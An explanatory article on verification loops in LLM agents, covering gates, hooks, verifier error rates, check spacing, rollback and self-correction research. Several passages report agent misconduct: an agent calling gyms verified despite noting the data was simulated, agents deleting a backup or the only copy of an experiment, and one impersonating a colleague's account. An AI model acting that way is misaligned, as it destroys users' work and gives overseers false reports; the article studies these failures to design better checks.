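# Verification loops in LLM agents: checking each step against an external signal before building on it

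## What a verification loop is

In an LLM agent, a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a file edit, database query, web search or purchase, and a tool carries it out. The model reads the result before choosing the next action. One task can take hundreds of actions, most of which depend on earlier ones. A verification loop pauses the agent after an important step, gets evidence from outside the model about whether the step worked, and lets the agent continue only if the evidence suggests it did.

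### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop keeps its prices as text, such as "1,299.50", and a function called `parse_price` turns that text into a number of dollars. A developer asks an agent to make the function return whole cents, and then to update `cart_total`, the code that calls `parse_price` and adds up a shopping cart. The agent starts with the function:

```python
def parse_price(text):
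    return int(float(text) * 100)
```

The *harness*, which is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, keeps state and enforces limits, now runs a test. The test calls `parse_price("1,299.50")` and requires the answer 129950. It fails with the message `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,299.50'`, because Python's `float` does not accept the comma. The harness adds the message to the model's next prompt, and the model writes a second version that strips out commas first:

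```python
def parse_price(text):
    return int(float(text.replace(",", "")) * 100)
```

This time the test passes. Only then does the agent open the file that holds `cart_total` and change it to work in cents.

The *trajectory* of the run is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations, in order. The edit to `parse_price` is a *consequential step* because `cart_total` will rely on it. A step is also consequential if it changes something outside the agent, as sending an email does. Reading a file usually isn't consequential. The test result is an *external signal*, meaning evidence about a step that the model did not produce by judging its own output. If the model had reread its edit and declared it sound, that would not have been an external signal.

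A *verifier* is anything that returns a verdict on a step. Here it was a test, but it can also be a database, a written rule, a second model or a person. A verifier made of deterministic code that compares an action or output with stated rules is a *validator*, and a language model in the same role is a *model judge*. The point between the two edits, which the agent could not pass until the test succeeded, is a *gate*. The second version of the function is a *repair*, a new attempt at a step after a verifier has rejected the previous one. Ray and Goyal (2026) use the word in the same way in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, and add that the repaired version must pass the external validator because the model cannot accept its own answer.

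All of this happens during the run, so the test is a *run-time check*. An *offline evaluation* scores recorded or finished runs and cannot change them.

### The loop in pseudocode

Stripped of the shop and its prices, the procedure looks like this:

```
verify_step(task, expectation, limit):
    feedback = none
    repeat at most `limit` times:            # the attempt limit
        step   = model proposes a step, given task and feedback
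        result = harness carries out the step, or simulates it
        signal = harness runs the check on the result
        if signal meets expectation:
            return ACCEPT                    # the gate opens
        feedback = what failed, and what the check expected
        if the failed step left changes that would get in the way:
            UNDO them

# next pass = REPAIR
    return HAND OVER to a person, with the trajectory
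```

The loop takes the expectation as an input before the model proposes anything. In the price task, the expectation was the number 129950. If the agent wrote the expectation after seeing the output, it could write one that matched, and a wrong output could pass the comparison.

Whether the harness should carry out a step or only simulate it depends on whether it can undo the step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, actions on remote systems such as databases, outside services and deployments have no such checkpoint, and the user controls them through permissions instead. These steps have to be checked before they run, using a dry run or the text of the proposed action. Ray and Goyal did not face this problem, because their agents wrote short plans for a text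 adventure game and the harness ran each new plan in a fresh copy of the game, so failed attempts needed no undo step.

The attempt limit keeps a stuck agent from spending money forever, and designers set it low. Ray and Goyal allowed four model calls per game. An example prompt in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sets a target quality score of 90 for a web page and adds "stop after 5 tries". According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a developer using Claude Code can attach a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn while a check fails. After the script blocks the agent 8 times in a row, Claude Code ends the turn anyway.

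What a loop does when it reaches its limit matters as much as how high the limit is. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar verify-then-correct loop, in which a model consults a search engine or a code interpreter, critiques its answer and revises it. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop returns it. If the loop runs out of iterations, it returns the last revision without verifying it. That is reasonable for a question-answering benchmark, where some answer is better than none, but an agent that builds on the result would be treating a failed check as a pass. The pseudocode above therefore ends by handing over to a person, and a developer whose agent stops after eight refusals should treat the stop as a failure.

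### Observing, checking and blocking

Every agent reads the output of its tools, but it can do so without verifying anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core loop of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model outputs either a tool call or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes its final message, which ends the turn. No step in this core loop compares a tool's output with an expected result.

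An agent in such a loop is observing its results. In the price task, it would see the `ValueError` and very likely fix it, since the message is hard to miss. But if the first edit had returned 1299 instead of crashing, and the agent had merely printed the value, the prompt would contain the wrong number with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

Checking adds a comparison between the result and the expected value, here 129950. The test either passes or fails, so a wrong number is now as obvious as a crash. But a failed test doesn't by itself stop the model, which could decide that the test is out of date and go on to edit `cart_total`.

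Blocking removes that choice, and Claude Code does it with a *hook*, a script or other handler that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example that blocks destructive commands. In it, the model generates a call to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete a folder and everything in it. Before the command runs, the harness passes its text to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason. The harness then cancels the command and passes the reason to the model. If the script finds nothing wrong, it returns no decision, and the command still has to pass the normal permission rules.

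A hook's timing determines what it can block. A hook that runs before a tool call can prevent the call, while one that runs after a successful call can report a problem only once the file has changed. A hook that runs at the end of the turn, like the one with the limit of eight, keeps the agent from declaring the job finished but doesn't stop it from editing `cart_total` before then. To reproduce the price task, a developer would need a hook that runs before each edit and rejects changes to the cart code while the `parse_price` test is failing.

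A written instruction is weaker than any of these. Developers often put "always run the tests" in the standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. Anthropic calls such instructions advisory, unlike hooks, which run every time. Its guide describes a range of arrangements between the two, from a request in a single prompt to a separate evaluator that re-checks a stated goal after every turn. Stronger arrangements take longer to set up but need less supervision afterwards.

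Sources differ on whether a verification loop must stop work from continuing until the check passes. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) defines the loop as an iterative process in which Claude "checks and attempts to fix the work", and does not mention a gate. An agent that runs the tests, sees a failure, attempts one fix and moves on would meet that definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) comes closer to requiring a pass. It describes programmatic checks between the steps of a workflow and shows them as a gate in its diagram. Ray and Goyal's harness is stricter still, because only external gates can accept a candidate, and code rather than the model counts the calls and keeps the state. They argue that a loop run purely by prompting makes the model track its own progress and judge its own completion while also trying to produce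 the work. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it, since all their experiments used the same code-controlled harness.

### Where the loop came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) supplied the observing part by prompting a model to alternate written thoughts with actions and feeding each action's result back as an observation. At time *t*, the agent chooses its next action based on the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which contains all observations and actions so far. A thought counts as an action that changes only the context and brings back no observation. Looking things up kept the model closer to the facts. In a hand-labelled sample of wrong answers to multi-step questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools and for none of ReAct's. In 23% of ReAct's failures, a search had come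 back empty or useless. In another 47%, the reasoning went wrong, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The method had no separate check that could catch a useless search before the next step used its result.

A few months later, two groups added a step that judged the agent's work. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short reflection on each failed attempt and keep it in memory for the next one. In a text game about household chores, a rule declared an attempt failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The game then reset and the agent tried again with its notes. After 12 rounds, it had completed 130 of 134 tasks.

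In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the model's program, gave it the results, and repeated until the feedback said the program was correct or ten turns had passed. Most successful repairs took three turns or fewer. On translating C++ functions into Python, GPT-4 improved from 77.3% to 90.4% correct with test results in the loop, but only to 78.4% without running the tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the loop's benefit, because the model could see all ten tests for each problem and kept revising until it passed them. Shinn and colleagues objected to Self-Debug on these grounds. In a fairer second experiment, the model saw one test per problem while two stayed hidden. The external signal still helped, but much less, as GPT-4 rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with execution and to 76.4% without it.

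Both systems judged a whole attempt, either a finished program or a finished game. After a failure, Reflexion restarted the game, while Self-Debug gave the program back to the model to fix. Coding agents now routinely check their work in the middle of a longer run, before starting steps that depend on the result. When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code typically runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Osmani argues that a developer who must check everything by hand can supervise one or two agents, while one whose agents check their own work against tests can run dozens or hundreds.

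### The two ways a verifier can be wrong

A check can pass something wrong, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail something right, which is a *false rejection*. A spell checker does both when it passes "a letter form the bank", because "form" is a word, and underlines a correctly spelled surname.

The price task contains a false acceptance. The repaired `parse_price` handles 1,299.50 correctly but gets 19.99 wrong. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 19.99 times 100 comes out as 1998.9999999999998, and `int` drops the fraction, leaving 1998 cents. The test passed because it used a price ending in .50, which a computer stores exactly, and the cart now undercharges by a cent on some items. A false rejection could have happened just as easily. If the project still had an old test requiring `parse_price("5.00")` to return 5 dollars, the new function would have failed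 it by returning cents, as the developer asked.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong steps that a verifier passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct steps that it fails. Neither gives the chance that a step which passed is wrong, because that also depends on how often the agent errs. Take a verifier that passes 25% of wrong steps and fails 10% of correct ones:

| Out of 100 steps | Wrong steps that pass | Correct steps that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
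| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent gets 20 wrong | 5 | 72 | 6% |
| Agent gets 60 wrong | 15 | 36 | 29% |

The verifier is the same in both rows, and a pass means much less in the second.

Papers do not always specify which error rate they report. Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests for programming problems and reported a "false positive" rate of 1.4% on one benchmark, HumanEval, and 16.3% on another, MBPP. Both rates are the share of passing programs that were wrong, as in the last column of the table. GPT-4 solved about 80% of each benchmark in a single try. With the loop, it solved 91% of HumanEval but only 77% of MBPP, where too many wrong programs had passed the tests. The tests also rejected correct programs, which made up 59% of the failures on MBPP.

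Shinn and colleagues preferred false rejections to false acceptances because an agent may notice that a test is wrong and keep its program, whereas a false acceptance ends the work immediately. This reasoning holds only if the agent can overrule the test. If every program must pass, a bad test uses up attempts until the limit, and each repair risks breaking code that worked. Osmani warns that tests that fail at random train the agent to rerun them rather than fix the code.

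False acceptances are harder to notice because nothing happens when one occurs. The usual way to find them is to run *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, on work that passed the visible tests. Ray and Goyal ran a small trial of this kind on 15 HumanEval problems, with one visible test for each and the full test suite held out. Their model passed all 15 visible tests on its first attempt, but one program failed the held-out suite. The harness used only one of the four calls available for that problem, because a repair starts only when a verifier rejects something.

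## How early errors spread, and where to put the checks

When a wrong function passes its test, later steps build on it, and the damage grows until something exposes the error. Checking every step would expose errors soonest, but checks can be slow and expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that adding a single verifier to a model's output multiplied the running time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. A designer therefore has to choose which steps to check, and the choice depends on how errors spread.

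### If errors were independent

Suppose a task needs 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. If errors are independent, all 50 steps succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Checks that catch and repair 90% of the errors reduce the rate of uncorrected errors to one step in a thousand, which raises the chance of success to 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%.

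*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can finish. An agent with accuracy *p* per step can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. It therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, or about 693 steps at 99.9%. Repairing nine errors in ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

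The 95.1% figure assumes favorable conditions for the checks: they never reject a correct step, they catch an error before another step uses it, and no repair breaks something else. Both figures also assume that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, which is usually false.

### Why errors come in clusters

An error can affect later steps because it stays in the text the model reads. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

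The more errors the researchers planted in the conversation history, the less accurate the model became. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Because the researchers controlled the number of planted errors, the rest of the decline shows that errors in the history cause new ones. Models that reason at length before answering showed little of this effect, so agents built on them are probably less prone to it.

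Errors also spread through files, databases and anything else the agent has changed, and reasoning doesn't prevent this. If `parse_price` returns the wrong number of cents, every cart total that uses it is wrong, however carefully the model writes the rest of the code.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters in real runs. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 of agents doing computer tasks in a terminal, 565 of agents fixing software and 102 of agents analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

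In the software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were about 14 times as likely after a wrong step in software and 11 times as likely in computer use. Some of this clustering would appear even if no error caused another, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids that problem, but its task, adding up numbers, is much simpler than fixing software.

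Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a first mistake. This pooled figure is weighted towards computer use, which supplied most of the trajectories. It also leaves out the 43% of failed runs in which problems built up gradually and no single mistake stood out.

In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged alone. For example, an agent can accurately summarize a wrong table. A check on only the latest action would miss the error, so a useful check has to examine the accumulated result, including the table.

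### Why software agents recovered more often

After a first mistake, the software agents solved the task 72% of the time and the computer-use agents 19%. But the software agents' reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases, while the computer-use agents usually acknowledged it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. When a software agent breaks something, a failing test or an error message exposes it, and a passing test then confirms the fix. A computer-use agent may realise that something is wrong but get little evidence about whether its fix worked.

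Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either kind of task. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they had and 16% when they hadn't. This supports the case for external signals, but not conclusively. The two groups worked on different benchmarks, and the software tasks may have been easier to recover from mistakes in. Language models judged whether the agents had noticed, and Rahman and colleagues call the recovery findings directional because the samples were small.

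They also tested whether a model judge could find the first mistake afterwards. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, gave 1,423 of the labelled trajectories to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best judge named the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best score was 63.2%. Judges often came close. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised GPT-5.5's score on software from 21.9% to 48.7%. Newer models may do better, but these judges could see how the run ended, which a judge working during a run can't.

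Scout, a small model trained on the labels, located mistakes better than the large judges. When it chose among several finished attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Rahman and colleagues did not test stopping an agent at the right moment, which is harder to set up than choosing among finished attempts.

Regular checks make mistakes easier to find. If the check at step 20 passes and the one at step 40 fails, the error probably occurred between those steps.

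### How early the trouble starts

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that eventually caused them to fail. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible symptoms by about step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the annotators saw no successful recovery after that point. Even so, in a typical run, a harness that responded only to visible symptoms would have acted too late, while a check around step 10 might have helped.

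Rahman and colleagues also found a median first mistake at step 7 in the failed terminal runs, and at step 14 in the software runs. Both groups used Terminal-Bench and several of the same models, which makes their agreement on step 7 weaker confirmation.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents divide up a task. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human annotators repeated it to measure agreement. The only comparison is a partial one, with 88 runs in which people had previously labelled the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that label in 59% of these runs. It placed the origin earlier than the label in 37 runs, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

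In those 88 runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent, asked to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

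These figures show that many failures were detectable with information the agents already had, which a harness could have compared with the agents' claims. They don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs. If an agent read the contradicting evidence and fixed the problem, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

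Detection alone would not have been enough. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a small model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Clean runs become contaminated at the same rate in both cases, so the whole gain comes from recovery.

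### How far apart to put the checks

A second simple model, also with invented numbers, illustrates roughly how far apart to space checks. In this model, a check takes as much work as *c* ordinary steps, the agent makes an error with probability *p* at each step, and the harness runs a check after every *k* steps. If the check fails, the agent redoes all *k* steps.

Spread over the block, the check costs *c*/*k* per step. The block contains an error with probability of about *pk*, and redoing it takes *k* steps, which adds about *pk* per step. The total overhead per step is therefore about

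*c*/*k* + *pk*

Longer blocks make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*k*² + *p*, equals zero, which gives *k* = √(*c*/*p*). If a check takes 4 steps and the agent errs once in 100 steps, *k* = √(4/0.01) = 20.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking, per step | Cost of redoing work, per step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
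| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The total overhead changes slowly near its lowest point, so a rough estimate of *p* is good enough. If the estimate is four times too high or too low, the spacing is off by a factor of two and the overhead rises only from 0.40 to 0.50. Checking after every step has ten times the overhead of the best spacing.

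Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact formula. For a task of *n* steps, the expected work is (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ, where the last factor is the average number of attempts a block needs. With the same numbers, the best spacing between checks is about 18 steps. The simple formula gives 20 because it ignores that a redone block needs another check and may fail again.

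The square root comes from an old rule for how often to save progress on long computing jobs in case the machine crashes. That rule gives √(2*c*/*p*), or about 28 steps. The 2 is there because a crash is obvious immediately, so on average it destroys only half a block of work. An agent's error can stay hidden until the next check, by which time the whole block may depend on it.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made errors on 4.9% of steps. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains were correct. In a separate set of 100 chains, the model was checked every four steps and returned to the last good point after each failure, and 99 were correct. They also compared spacings when a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the spacings they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively took the least total work, as the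 formula had predicted.

Those tests used a checking program that was always right, and the formula assumes independent errors. Clustered errors do limited harm to the formula, because redoing a block takes the same work whether it has one error or three. The formula depends on how often a run with no errors so far makes its first one. Rahman and colleagues' error rates after a correct step, 3.0% in software and 5.3% in computer use, roughly approximate this. If a check takes as much work as four steps, the exact formula then gives a check about every 10 steps for software and every 7 for computer use.

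Other departures from the formula's assumptions matter more. An agent that redoes a block with the same information may repeat its mistake until the loop hits its limit. A verifier that misses errors lets them into the next block. The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the block is. When a person or a model has to read every step, the work grows with the length of the block, so waiting to check saves nothing. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that checking after every step then takes the least work overall.

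The formula also treats all steps alike. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) schedules human checks for a plan whose steps are known in advance. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the plan, finding the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point, so the gaps between checks can be uneven. At each checkpoint, the person confirms the result or, if it looks wrong, finds and corrects the first bad step. The agent then redoes only the steps after the corrected one.

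Most agents choose their steps as they go, so a harness cannot calculate such a schedule. It can still put checks where a mistake would spread furthest, starting with the task description and the plan. In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, the error occurred before the work started, usually because one agent passed a garbled question to the others. In the larger study by Rahman and colleagues, reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. If the language models that classified these mistakes were right, a harness that reacts only to failed commands will mostly catch the consequences of earlier errors.

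After the plan, the harness should check each result before the agent builds on it, as in the price task, even if the last check was only two steps earlier. In long stretches with no obvious dependency, it should fall back on the spacing formula and check after about √(*c*/*p*) steps.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The spacing formula assumes that fixing an error takes *k* repeated steps. But if an agent has paid the wrong supplier, repeating the block won't fix the problem and may pay the supplier again. Steps like this need a check beforehand, no matter how recently the last check passed.

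As a rough rule, a check that catches every error is worth running when *c* < *p* × *L*, where *c* is the number of steps the check takes, *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, and *L* is the number of steps needed to repair a wrong action. With *c* = 4 and *p* = 0.01, the check is worth running before any action whose failure would take more than 400 steps to repair, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

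Sometimes an agent's only mistake is the order of its steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes an agent that deleted the backup during a database migration before the data transfer had finished. Deleting the backup was a normal part of the job, but the agent should have waited until a check confirmed that all the data had arrived.

Rahman and colleagues report a similar loss in a run that counted as a success. An agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. One of the audit's two model judges found irreversible, destructive actions in 3 of the runs scored as solved, and the other found them in 14.

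An agent that doesn't recognise a risk won't ask for a check, so the harness has to identify risky actions itself, for instance with a validator that inspects each command before it runs. The harness can also delay an action's effect. For example, it can hold an agent's emails in an outbox and send them once the whole batch has passed. Until then, fixing a mistake takes no more than a rewrite, so the ordinary rule for spacing checks applies again.

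### Checkpoints and rollback

To redo a block, the harness needs a *checkpoint*, which is an earlier saved copy of the state. A *rollback* returns to that checkpoint, and it has to restore both the environment and the model's record of the conversation. If the harness restores only the files, the conversation will still describe edits that no longer exist. Restoring only the conversation leaves the bad edits on disk, with no record of them in the conversation.

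A complete restoration also erases the model's record of why it failed, so it may do the same thing again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rollback-Induced Reflection, which keeps a separate memory that the rollback doesn't erase. This memory contains the goal, facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current state because the rollback has just changed it.

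Suppose the agent in the price task converts `parse_price` and `cart_total` to cents, discovers the rounding error, and rolls back both edits. It should still remember that prices can contain commas and that `int` drops fractions of a cent, but discard any record that `cart_total` works in cents, because that is no longer true. Otherwise, it might skip an edit it has to make again.

In Yu and colleagues' system, a model reviews the run when the agent asks for help or after a set number of steps. It waits longer before the next review if it finds fewer signs of trouble. If a review leads to a rollback, a second prompt narrows the search to the part of the run that probably caused the failure. The system then returns to the latest checkpoint in that part without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

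The researchers tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a simulated set of science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The agent completed 67.9% of the tasks with no recovery method, 70.5% with notes but no rollback, 69.4% with rollback but no notes, and 76.8% with both. Across three models and three benchmarks, the full method had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was GAIA, a set of research questions, with the strongest model, where Reflexion scored 52.6% and the full method scored 50.7%. Reflexion keeps notes but doesn't restore an earlier point within the run. Yu and colleagues partly blame the 24-step limit, which left little room to try again after a rollback.

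These results support combining rollback with memory, but they are weaker evidence for external checks, because the reviewer was the same language model as the agent. A harness could use the same rollback and memory but trigger the rollback when a test fails. The benchmarks also suited rollback, because the harness could restore everything the agent needed to redo its work.

Outside a benchmark, many of an agent's actions have effects that restoring a checkpoint can't undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring its memory and files would leave the renamed account and the misdirected message in place. A restored agent can also repeat actions that are no longer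 in its memory. In UndoBench, a benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated an outside action in 53% of trials. The harness therefore needs to keep a log of completed outside actions that the rollback doesn't erase, and the agent needs to check it before acting again.

Almost none of the agents in the 95 failed runs changed anything outside their own systems, so external effects are not the main reason rollback looked weak. According to the model that annotated the runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent does not fix. Nobody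 reran the agents to test these judgements. But if one agent has given another the wrong question, returning the second agent to an earlier step does not correct the question. The harness has to check it against the user's original request and correct it before the work restarts.

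## Can the model's own judgement serve as the check?

No test suite covers what the user meant, so a person or a model has to compare a garbled question with the user's original request. The easiest option is for the harness to prompt the agent's own model to review its work. Researchers call it *intrinsic self-correction* when a model reviews and revises its answer without new external evidence.

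### The case against

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

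| | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed twice, unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key stops the model from replacing a right answer and shows when an answer is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, this feedback accounts for most of the improvement. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out would fix half of GPT-3.5's mistakes in two tries and score 87.9%, almost as high as the model's 89.7%. An agent doing real work has no answer key. Huang and colleagues traced the gains in two earlier studies to this kind of feedback. One was Reflexion, though the objection applies only to its question-answering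 experiment, not to the household game or the programming problems.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first maths answer. When it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not tell whether their reasoning was correct, and that asking them to find problems made them more likely to change something. They tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo, and none improved accuracy. The least harmful one asked the model to verify its answer and explain, and after two rounds accuracy had fallen by half a point on each benchmark. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions each, so the fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is 13 questions, and the smaller declines may be noise.

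The paper identifies two other flaws in studies that made self-correction look better than it was. The first is that reviewing an answer takes extra computation, which may improve results more when used for a majority vote. On school maths problems, three copies of a model debating their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The second flaw is a poor first prompt. In a writing task with a list of required words, the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When the original prompt included the full requirements, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

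CRITIC lets a model consult a search engine or code interpreter before revising its answer, which allows a direct comparison of review with and without outside evidence. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT scored 51.8% before review, 62.0% after review with search, and 55.2% after review in which it had to supply the evidence from memory. An older model, text-davinci-003, rose from 44.2% to 50.0% with search but fell to 42.0% without it. On GSM8K, where ChatGPT wrote a short program for each problem, the interpreter added little. The score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. Gou and colleagues put worked examples of critiques in their prompts, which may be why unaided review did better here than in Huang and colleagues' tests.

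*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for such comparisons. A test is unrealistic if it uses information unavailable in practice, such as the answer key. It is unfair if the first answer was worse than it needed to be. Adding a search engine only at the review stage is unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. Adding a code interpreter at that stage is fair, because a program has to be written before it can be run.

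By this standard, ChatGPT's jump to 62.0% overstates the value of checking. Most of the benefit remained when Gou and colleagues ran a fairer version, in which the first answer already drew on search results. Review with search then raised ChatGPT's score from 52.0% to 60.4% on the ambiguous questions and from 63.7% to 75.5% on trivia, but lowered it from 39.1% to 37.9% on questions that combine several facts.

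Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself by prompting alone on general tasks. The main difficulty was finding the mistake. Self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, or where developers had trained a model for it on a lot of data.

### The case for

They also found an exception for some answers that break into parts, each easier to check than the whole was to produce. A model asked to list ten politicians born in Boston may include some born elsewhere, yet answer correctly when asked where each one was born. An agent's plan can sometimes be checked in parts too, if each step can be compared with one line of the request.

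Later models are also better at catching errors while they reason. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model plant an error in it, and then let the first model continue as if the error were its own. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems with planted errors, down from 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%.

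This shows that a strong reasoning model can abandon reasoning that appears to be its own. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors were probably easy to spot. In one example, the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay and the altered solution used 1.5, so the model could find the error by rereading the problem. But when an agent misunderstands how a codebase works, there may be nothing in its prompt that contradicts the misunderstanding.

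### What has changed since 2023

Unaided review no longer consistently lowers a model's accuracy, but it still often does. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models, including some reasoning models, revise their answers once. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The study did not include the leading closed models.

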